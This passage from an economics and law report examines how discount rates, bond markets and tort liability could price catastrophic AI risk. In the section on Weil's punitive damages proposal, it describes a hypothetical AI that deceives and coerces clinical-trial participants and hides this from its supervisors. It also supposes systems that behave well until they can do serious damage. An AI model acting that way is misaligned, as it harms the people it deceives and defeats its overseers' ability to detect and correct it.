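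Most people who fear extinction from AI wouldn't have to change Stern's rate by much. Ord's one-in-six risk by 2100 is about 0.23 percent a year, which would raise the rate from 1.4 to about 1.5 percent. In the running example, the 20-year loss would fall from $12.1 billion to $11.8 billion. The hazard matters much more for losses in the distant future, or when it reaches several percent a year.

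### Rates that decline with time

A government that can't choose between a high discount rate and a low one should average the present values they produce, not the rates themselves. Suppose 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and less than one cent at 5 percent. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent, below the 3 percent midpoint.

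The corresponding rate is 2.6 percent for a dollar in 20 years and 1.2 percent for a dollar in 300 years. The low rate dominates over long periods because the high rate's part of the average soon becomes negligible. Uncertainty about the rate therefore gives distant losses more weight than the midpoint rate would.

Britain adopted declining discount rates in 2003, and many governments followed. Freeman and Groom tested the idea on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth produced almost no decline in the rate. The rate fell substantially only if the economy might enter a long period of slower growth. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to drop from 1.5 to 1 percent over the next century.

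Freeman and Groom recommend 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only to the years in its band. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years would count as $78 billion today, compared with $52 billion at a constant 3 percent. For still longer periods, small errors in the rate change the result so much that they advise officials to stop using a standard rate and analyse the effects on wellbeing directly.

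### Official rates in Britain and the United States

Britain's old discount rate of 3.5 percent combined 0.5 percent for time preference, 2 percent for growth with a curvature of 1, and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. According to Freeman and Groom, the 1 percent covered extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, with no breakdown among them.

Freeman and Groom's review keeps the 1 percent but redefines it as a premium for systematic risk, because most public projects pay off best when the country is already doing well. The other 2 percent is the rate for a benefit without that risk. For that rate, the Ramsey rule gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%, and the possibility of rare economic disasters lowers this to 1.875 percent. Freeman and Groom then rounded it up to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice.

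Projects that protect society against disasters pay off when people are poorest and need help most, so the review recommends a discount rate of only 1.5 percent for them. Its examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A measure against a recoverable AI catastrophe would seem to qualify, though HM Treasury would have to agree. At the lower rates, a $1 trillion loss 100 years from now would count as $339 billion today instead of $78 billion.

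HM Treasury updated its manual in October 2026. University of York (2026) reports that the government cut the main discount rate to 3 percent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

In 2003, the White House budget office told US agencies to use both 3 percent, based on how people trade present for future consumption, and 7 percent, based on the return on private investment. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 guidance. The table applies these rates to the running example without raising the value of life over time.

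| Official rate | Loss counted today | Better decision at a $10 billion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain before October 2026: 3.5% | $8.0 billion | Deploy |
| Britain since October 2026: 3% | $8.9 billion | Deploy |
| British review, disaster protection: 1.5% | $11.9 billion | Cancel |
| United States, 2023 guidance: 2% | $10.8 billion | Cancel |
| United States, 2003 guidance: 3% and 7% | $8.9 billion and $4.1 billion | Deploy |

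A change of president could thus reverse the decision without any new evidence about the system. Freeman and Groom want officials to stop testing how results change with different discount rates, because they think HM Treasury should have one best view. That would avoid arguments over ordinary projects such as roads and hospitals. But when an AI deployment breaks even at 2.4 percent, using a single rate would hide how much the decision depends on that rate.

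They make an exception for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate, which officials would assess directly instead of applying a standard rate. Transformative AI clearly belongs in that group. In a passage on environmental losses, they also recommend assessing irreversible harm with "real options" methods, which put a value on being able to wait and learn.

In the running example, suppose a year of research would show that the chance of extinction is either 1 in 500,000 or zero, with both equally likely. Deploying now has an expected value of $1.1 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, with the harm 20 years away. If the developer waits, it cancels deployment if the research finds a risk and earns the $10 billion a year later if it finds none. Waiting is worth $4.9 billion, over four times as much. A calculation that only compares deploying now with never deploying would leave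 out the value of waiting.

### The shorter horizons of the people who decide

We can't predict how developers and ministers will behave from the social rate, even if it is well chosen. Freeman and Groom estimate that British shares return about 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, which yield about 2 percent after inflation. An investor who wants a 7 percent return would count the $16 billion loss as $4.1 billion today, even if the company had to pay all of it.

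Individuals can be far more impatient. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33 percent a year, compared with around 5 percent in most models of the whole economy. At 33 percent, the $16 billion loss shrinks to about $53 million. The estimates vary enormously between experiments, so that figure illustrates how much personal impatience could matter, but it is not a forecast of how a company would act.

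The chance of leaving a job has the same effect as the death rate in Growiec and Prettner's model. A manager with a 10 percent chance of leaving each year has a 12 percent chance of still being there after 20 years. If they care only about losses during their time at the company and also discount at 7 percent, they would count the loss as about $500 million. A politician who faces an election every five years, with even odds each time, has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four in a row.

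Even shareholders who plan to sell soon can have a reason to care about distant liabilities. A lawsuit expected in year 20 lowers the price they can sell at next year, much as a bad roof lowers the price of a house. But this works only if buyers expect the company to pay, so it doesn't apply to extinction, after which no damages would be paid.

A charge at the time of deployment avoids much of this problem. The government can use its own discount rate to calculate the charge, and the manager has to pay it that year, even if they plan to leave soon. Politicians would still set the charge, but fixing the discount rate in law, with a review every few years, would make it harder for a minister to lower the charge quietly before an election.

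## Reading what financial markets already price

Setting a charge on AI deployment requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, and published estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000. Financial markets might give better estimates than surveys, because traders who misjudge a risk lose money. If bond prices already reflected the chance of an AI disaster, a government could infer it from them.

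### Why boom and doom both raise interest rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued for looking at bonds. They start from the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 30 years have little reason to save for that date. They therefore lend less, and borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the Ramsey rule, an expected boom raises the growth term, and the danger of extinction raises the time preference.

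A growth boom would sharply raise real interest rates. With a time preference of 1 percent and a curvature of 1, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. No real rate in their data exceeded 5 percent.

If investors think extinction is more likely, they will pay less for long-term bonds, and real interest rates will rise. At a real rate of 1.6 percent, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs $62 today. If buyers come to believe that humanity has a 1 percent chance of going extinct each year, they will expect only a 74 percent chance that anyone will be alive to collect. They will pay about $46, and the real rate will rise to about 2.6 percent.

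The American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, after averaging 0.7 percent over the year. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets put a low probability on either outcome in the next 30 to 50 years.

Even a high real interest rate would be hard for a regulator to use, because it wouldn't show whether traders expected faster growth or a higher risk of extinction, and only the extinction risk would justify a charge. One extra percentage point could come from an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year or, at a curvature of 1, from one more point of growth.

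### How well the theory fits the data

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the growth half of the argument with professional forecasts from 89 countries. Where they had data on inflation-linked bonds, each additional percentage point of expected GDP growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they had to estimate the real rate from ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the increase was only 0.19 points. They put more trust in comparing changes in forecasts with changes in rates, which gave an average increase of 0.53 points.

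Expected growth explained at most 27 percent of the variation in real rates, and usually less than 10 percent. The sample also leaves out cases where a growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, so applying the results to growth of 30 percent a year means extrapolating far beyond the data.

The evidence that people invest less when they expect to die sooner comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. None of these studies measures how extinction risk affects interest rates.

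The theory also has exceptions on the growth side. When growth is uncertain, Chow and colleagues give the rule as:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ² · Var

Here θ is the curvature, as before, and Var is the variance of growth. The last term is negative because people save more when they are less sure how rich they will be. With a curvature of 2, one more point of expected growth adds two points to the real rate. But if AI also raises the variance from zero to 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points), the last term subtracts the same two points.

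New products can also break the link between expected growth and higher real interest rates. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, an extra dollar stays valuable even to the rich, so they have no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Neither exception applies to extinction risk, which raises the real rate in every model that Chow and colleagues examined.

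### Two readings of low rates, and a third

Chow and colleagues offer two interpretations of the low rates in 2022. Either traders were right that transformative AI was decades away, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply for a long term or betting that real rates would rise. They roughly estimate that, if traders were wrong, there was at least $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone.

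The second reading assumes that traders can profit from a correct forecast. A trader who sells the 30-year bond at $62 earns $16 if other traders come to accept the 1 percent hazard and the price falls to $46. If they never accept it, the trader earns nothing from being right, because extinction ends the market before anyone settles up. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AGI and the EMH* suggests that traders may not analyse transformative AI because they can't profit from doing so. If so, a government would learn very little about the danger from low rates.

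In March 2026, interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Halperin discussed why in an interview recorded that month for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so how rates move when news about AI arrives may be more informative. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines these movements around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The dates run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, and 16 fall in 2025.

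For each date, they tracked the yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. The window starts before the release because outside testers often see a model before the public does. Where windows overlapped, they used a regression to divide the daily changes among the releases.

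Yields fell, usually starting 10 to 15 trading days before the release. At some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks. A drop of that size raises the price of a 20-year bond with no interim payments by about 2 percent.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. Around the other 13, where it moved later, yields moved less, and by no more than chance could explain.

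Thirty events is a small sample, and bond yields move for many reasons, so it is important to test whether the results could be due to chance. In one test, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within each calendar year 5,000 times and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates as around the real releases. In another, they kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the resulting p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value of 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a result this extreme about one time in 20.

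| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 "faster" | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 "slower" | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all releases is fragile. Correcting for the choice between two windows doubles the best p-value from 0.039 to 0.078. The result for the "faster" releases is stronger, with a p-value of 0.014 after the same correction. It also holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the mood of the news, at least for long-dated bonds. Dropping any one release makes little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

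### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi translate the fall in yields into beliefs with a simple model that treats the whole economy as one investor with a curvature of 2, who can trade every risk. In this model, a release would on average have lowered either the investor's forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability they assign to an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, since a bond would be useless to its owner in both cases.

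Multiplied by 30 releases, the changes come to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. The second figure is very hard to believe, because a yearly probability can't fall by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high or other news keeps raising it. A constant 2.93 percent a year would mean a 59 percent chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years, and it would have added about three points to a real rate that was only 1.6 percent.

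The direction is also odd, because it would mean that investors responded to faster AI progress by expecting less growth or less danger. Andrews and Farboodi call their assumptions implausible and conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

### Rival explanations

One solution is to drop the assumption of a single investor. Suppose AI raises total consumption by half over ten years but cuts the consumption of households that buy safe bonds by a tenth. At a curvature of 2, and ignoring impatience, the growth in total consumption implies a real rate of about 8 percent. But a dollar in ten years is worth 23 percent more to the bond buyers than a dollar today, so they would accept a real rate of about −2 percent.

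Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model along these lines. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The equity premium, the extra yearly return on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 to more than 20 percent.

The result depends on what a model assumes wealth gives its owners. The earlier paper *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. In the model, households therefore compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, which substantially raises interest rates during that period.

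Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a theory by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI enriches people who save most of what they gain. Their savings push interest rates down even if nobody expects to become poorer.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that AI makes US government debt safer. They use official budget figures showing that if productivity growth slows by 0.1 points a year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue but saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so most of the extra revenue is available to pay bondholders. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere they give 101 basis points for the same case.

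This theory is attractive partly because it needs only a small change in beliefs. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. Based on Kung and colleagues' figures, investors would have had to raise their growth forecast by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per release to produce that fall.

All four explanations fit a fall in yields, but they disagree about what else should happen when good news about AI arrives.

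| Explanation | What sets it apart | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One investor expects less growth or fewer extreme outcomes | Forecasts of total growth, or the odds of an extreme outcome, should fall | Falls are largest when Metaculus forecasts of AI move earlier |
| Gains go to owners of risky assets (Maresca) | Bond buyers should expect to consume less, and the equity premium should widen | No clear move in the S&P 500 or Nvidia shares, but no direct test |
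| Gains go to heavy savers (Caballero) | Saving by the rich should rise without anyone expecting to be poorer | No direct test |
| Government debt gets safer (Kung and colleagues) | Insurance against a US default should get cheaper, and Treasury yields should fall further than company yields | Five-year default insurance mostly didn't move, and company yields fell too |

The last row counts against the safer-debt theory, though not decisively. A five-year insurance contract could fail to reflect an improvement in government finances that builds up over 30 years. But five-year Treasury yields also fell, which a distant improvement doesn't easily explain.

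*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) extends the list to 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that the developer lets anyone download and run the trained model. Over 15 trading days either side of a release, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed models but rose by about 10 around open-weight ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero. Any explanation of the yield changes has to account for this difference between closed and open-weight models.

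If AI progress itself made government debt safer, closed and open-weight releases should both lower yields. The pattern fits better with theories about who gains from AI. Investors might expect closed models to enrich a few companies and their shareholders, and open-weight models to spread the gains to the households that buy bonds. Björkegren considers that possibility but doesn't test it. He also suggests that open-weight releases may lead firms to borrow more.

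His result is less secure than the original. In some tests, the rise around open-weight releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, although the gap between open and closed releases is more reliable. He also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which contradicts Andrews and Farboodi. When they added Meta and DeepSeek releases to their list, yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but the falls were less statistically significant.

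Because these disagreements are unresolved, a regulator can't use the fall in yields to set a charge. The same ten-basis-point fall could reflect expectations of more growth, less growth or a different division of the gains. Model releases are also a poor test of investors' fear, because a release can be good news about capability and bad news about safety at the same time. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face would make a better test, but the sample ends seven months before that attack.

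### A claim that nobody can collect

Traders can price a compensable catastrophe by trading a contract that pays out if it happens, as they already do with catastrophe bonds for storms and earthquakes. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the catastrophe in the running example happens this year, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Its average payout is one cent, but it should sell for more because it pays when people most need money. If the catastrophe halved the buyers' consumption, a dollar would be worth four times as much to them at a curvature of 2, so they would pay four cents. A regulator who read that price as a plain probability would overestimate the chance as 1 in 2,500.

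A contract that paid out on extinction would be worthless at any odds, because nobody could collect. A contract that pays $100 in 30 years if humanity survives wouldn't isolate the risk of extinction either. Apart from the risk of default, it is the same asset as an ordinary inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in 30 years, because the bond's owner can also enjoy the money only if humanity survives. The two should therefore have the same price, which falls when traders fear extinction more, but also when they expect an economic boom.

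Comparing the prices of two assets can remove the effect of extinction risk. Suppose one bond would be worth $60 today and another $40 if humanity were certain to survive until both pay out. With a 26 percent chance of extinction before then, they are worth $44.40 and $29.60, but the ratio of their prices is still 1.5. If the ratio changes, traders must have changed their minds about something other than the chance of extinction.

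Andrews and Farboodi applied this test to ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds that pay out on the same date. For bonds of about nine years or longer, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones around AI model releases. A change in the odds of extinction or abundance therefore can't fully explain why yields fell. Lower expected inflation in the distant future likely contributed. The test can't measure how likely extinction is, because that probability cancels out when the two kinds of bonds are compared.

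### Hedging the losses that people survive

Investors can partly protect themselves against AI outcomes in which they lose their income but survive. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a sudden jump in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI stocks do well in that event, so households buy them as insurance. If the jump has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI stocks in the model cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other stocks.

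AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline, and Chen warns in a preface that one of its propositions is wrong as written. That proposition concerns households that want to block AI development and doesn't affect the hedging argument. The factor of two, however, depends on invented inputs and is only an illustration. The model still shows that a high price for AI shares can reflect fear as well as hope, and that extinction risk shrinks the premium because AI shares, like all others, would be worthless after extinction.

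Hedging moves a loss from one person to another without reducing the chance of the disaster. It could even increase the danger, because investors who hedge by buying AI shares push up the share price, which makes it cheaper for AI companies to raise money.

A person who fears extinction has even fewer ways to hedge. The closest thing is an ordinary loan, since the borrower can spend the money now and never has to repay it if the world ends. The extra spending might make the remaining years more pleasant, but it doesn't compensate the borrower for losing their life.

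### A forecast is not a charge

Even if markets worked perfectly and everyone could see that the deployment in the running example carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, the developer would still earn its $10 billion and have no financial reason to buy the $200 million round of testing. To internalize the risk, the developer has to lose money when the risk rises, and a forecast alone doesn't make that happen.

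Markets can impose some of that loss, but usually on people who did not create the risk. If the deployment's 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction were immediate, it would lower the value of every long-term bond by a millionth. US government debt has a market value of about $32 trillion, so its holders would lose about $32 million. The developer would bear none of that loss unless it owned some of the bonds. The drop would also be too small to detect, at about 1/20,000 of a 2 percent change in the price of a 20-year bond.

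If fear of AI raised interest rates in general, borrowing would cost more for everyone, including hospitals and home buyers, and a careful developer would face the same increase as a reckless one. A developer's share price is a better measure because it should fall when investors expect the company to pay damages. But it reflects only the damages the company might actually have to pay. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can ignore at least $4 trillion of the $5 trillion loss.

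A government could connect the two kinds of price by basing its charge on a market forecast. If traders raised the odds of the catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the charge would rise from $500 million to $1 billion. This would give the developer a strong incentive to manipulate the market. Pushing the odds down from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would save it $250 million, so it could lose $100 million on bad trades and still gain $150 million. In a small market, $100 million might be enough to move the price. The government would have to bar developers from trading in the market, directly or through others, and would still need its own estimate of extinction risk.

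## Setting liability rules

Liability makes a developer pay after its system has harmed somebody, which gives the developer a reason to prevent the harm if it expects to pay. In the running example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay $5 trillion costs the developer $500 million on average, the same as a charge equal to the expected loss. The developer, which knows its own system best, can estimate the odds itself, so no official has to do so beforehand. A court only has to measure the harm that occurred.

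Lawsuits of this kind fall under tort law, which covers most wrongs for which one private party can sue another, apart from broken contracts.

### An ordinary case

In late 2024 the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric noticed that customers were cancelling their contracts. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the customers had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. The claim appeared in AI-generated text at the top of the results, and Google's correction tools did not remove it. Wolf River sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025, PPC Land reports. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025), the company claims it lost contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

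Liability suits this kind of harm well because the victim can measure its losses, the text is known to come from Google's system, and Google can afford to pay damages.

But Google pays only when victims sue and win. Suppose ten companies each lose $300,000 and only one wins a lawsuit. Google then pays $300,000 for $3 million of harm. A court could make Google pay for the rest by adding $2.7 million in punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

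Defamation suits over AI output can be hard to win. Bensinger explains in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that plaintiffs in many American defamation cases have to prove intent. That is difficult when no person wrote the words. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court dismissed the case in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't trusted the claim and soon found it was false.

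Plaintiffs may do better if they have warned the company before suing. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI summaries kept calling him a convicted murderer long after he complained. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that a Munich court ruled against Google over summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and that Google disputes the decision. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but it left the claims uncorrected (ASIS International, 2026).

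### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule for negligence that requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. This rule would require the $200 million round of testing in the running example, because it prevents $250 million of expected harm.

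The table compares the two rules for the compensable catastrophe, assuming that the developer can pay any award in full.

| Choice | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without testing | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deploy with testing | $200 million | $450 million | $450 million |

Both rules make testing the cheaper choice, but they differ in how much activity they allow. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses driving to distinguish care, which is how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, which is how many miles they drive. Under negligence, a developer that has tested its system owes nothing, so other people bear the remaining $250 million of expected harm.

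For a deployment with a $10 billion profit, that makes no difference to the decision. But suppose a deployment with the same risk would earn only $300 million. Under negligence, the developer would test, go ahead and keep $100 million, although testing and accidents together would cost society $450 million, whereas under strict liability it would cancel the deployment.

Courts also need different information under each rule. To find negligence, a court has to know which precautions were available, what they cost and how much they would have helped. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the victim must identify a reasonable step, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, objects that the evidence is inaccessible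 inside developers' laboratories. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took enough care, but it must still decide what caused the harm and how large it was.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. Suppose $100 million of research would cut the remaining $250 million of expected harm to $50 million. The research would save the developer $200 million in expected damages under strict liability. It would save nothing under negligence if, as is likely, the court did not blame the developer for failing to invent something.

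The case for strict liability is weaker when the developer can't reduce the remaining risk or insure against it. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, gives the example of an AI financial adviser whose clients lose money on good advice because the whole market falls. Strict liability would make the developer insure them against a crash. The case is mixed under Logue's test for a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system, because the developer can reduce the risk but insurers may be unable to spread the loss.

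The liability rule can also affect what evidence is available. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, finds that the best rule for medical AI depends on what a court can infer from the records, and that developers can design those records with future lawsuits in mind. A government that relies on liability would therefore need to specify what developers must record.

### Developers that cannot pay

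Liability loses much of its force when the harm exceeds what the defendant owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

The developer in the running example can lose only its $1 trillion, so its expected liability is $1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million, one-fifth of the $500 million expected loss. It faces no expected liability for extinction. Under strict liability, testing would halve the $100 million, saving the developer $50 million. The developer would skip the testing because it costs $200 million.

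Negligence gives a developer with limited assets a stronger reason to test than strict liability does, because testing removes all of its liability under negligence but only half under strict liability. Under negligence, testing would pay for itself if the developer were worth more than $2 trillion, compared with $4 trillion under strict liability. A $3 trillion developer would therefore test only under negligence, provided that the court knew the right standard of care, and a $1 trillion developer would not test under either rule. Shavell found the same pattern in general.

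The cap on liability can also push developers towards rarer and larger disasters. Suppose one design has a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 billion accident and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion accident. Each has an expected loss of $500 million, but if liability is capped at $1 trillion, the developer expects to pay $500 million for the first and only $100 million for the second. It could reduce its exposure further by moving the deployment into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary owned $10 billion and the courts didn't make the parent company pay, the expected liability for the second design would fall to $1 million.

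Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one remedy in which other AI developers cover the damages that one of them can't pay. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which could be measured by its computing power and AI revenue. In the running example, four other developers worth $1 trillion each could barely cover the missing $4 trillion, and paying it would ruin all of them.

Their combined expected cost would be $400 million. The $200 million of testing would save them $200 million and save the developer that runs it $50 million, so all five could gain by splitting its cost. But the developer at fault would still lose no more than $1 trillion, so the scheme works only if the others press it to be careful, and each of them might prefer to leave that to someone else.

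Most current claims are much smaller than those a catastrophe would produce. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers estimate the largest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $1 trillion company could pay that. The judgment-proof problem mainly concerns catastrophes, and compulsory insurance could add outside money only up to the policy limit.

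### Weil's proposal

Weil has proposed a way to charge developers for losses that no court could compensate. He sets it out in a law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and in several shorter pieces.

*Your AI Breaks It?* proposes first applying strict liability to dangerous AI systems. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when everyone is careful. The paper's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts could extend this category to the training and deployment of AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control, or legislators could require them to.

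In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for the risk of catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The accident shows that the system was pursuing its task in ways its operators never wanted, and a similar system might have done far worse.

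Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as their $100,000.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

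- N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, either because the legal system would be gone or because nobody could pay.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system.
- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
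- E_A is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

The last ratio directs punitive damages towards the most informative accidents. Suppose two accidents cause equal harm. In one, the system deceived its supervisors and E_P is 1. In the other, it made an arithmetic mistake and E_P is 0.2. The victims of the deception would receive five times as much in punitive damages as the victims of the mistake.

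Weil wants developers' expected payments to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause. His clinical trial example falls short of that because the developer pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong. If the chance of that were 1 percent, the expected payment would be $20 million. To raise the expected payment to $2 billion, the court would have to divide $2 billion by 1 percent and award $200 billion. Weil's formula includes this division if C_T is the harm expected before deployment, which is how he defines it. But he also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which omits the division.

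### How often warnings come

In the running example, the expected loss from extinction is $16 billion. If the deployment has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that serves as a warning, the punitive award should be $16 billion ÷ 0.01 = $1.6 trillion. That is more than the developer is worth, so it could not pay the full award, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

The table repeats the calculation for other odds. It leaves out the compensation for the smaller accident and the $100 million of expected liability for the compensable catastrophe.

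| Chance of a warning accident | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Expected payment | Decision without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 billion | $160 billion | $16 billion | Cancel |
| 1.6% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $16 billion | Cancel |
| 1% | $1.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | Break even |
| 0.1% | $16 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Deploy |

Even an award that the developer cannot fully pay can change its behaviour. Suppose the chance of a warning is 1 percent and the $200 million of testing halves the extinction risk. Testing then reduces the award to $800 billion, which the developer can pay, and reduces its expected payment from $10 billion to $8 billion. The developer would therefore run the tests and deploy, as it would under a full charge.

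Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if developers expected few warnings. Some dangerous systems might give none, for example by behaving well until they could do serious damage.

The developer could also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making extinction less likely. Suppose a cheap software change cut the chance of a smaller accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but left the extinction risk unchanged. The award would rise tenfold to offset the lower chance, but the developer couldn't pay the increase, so its expected payment would drop from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil acknowledges this danger and relies on the E terms to concentrate damages on accidents whose prevention also reduces the larger risk, but those terms can't help once the award exceeds what the developer owns.

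### Objections and Weil's replies

A jury would have to estimate a risk on which experts differ by a factor of 10,000. Weil replies that anyone who sets safety rules must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he adds that juries can be imprecise as long as they aren't biased in one direction.

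Jury awards that are right on average still charge the developer too little if some exceed what it can pay. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, juries are equally likely to choose $400 billion or $1.2 trillion, and the developer can pay at most $1 trillion. It would then pay an average of $700 billion. Weil also wants the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before deployment, without raising the estimate merely because an accident followed. Jurors who have spent weeks hearing about the accident may struggle to do that.

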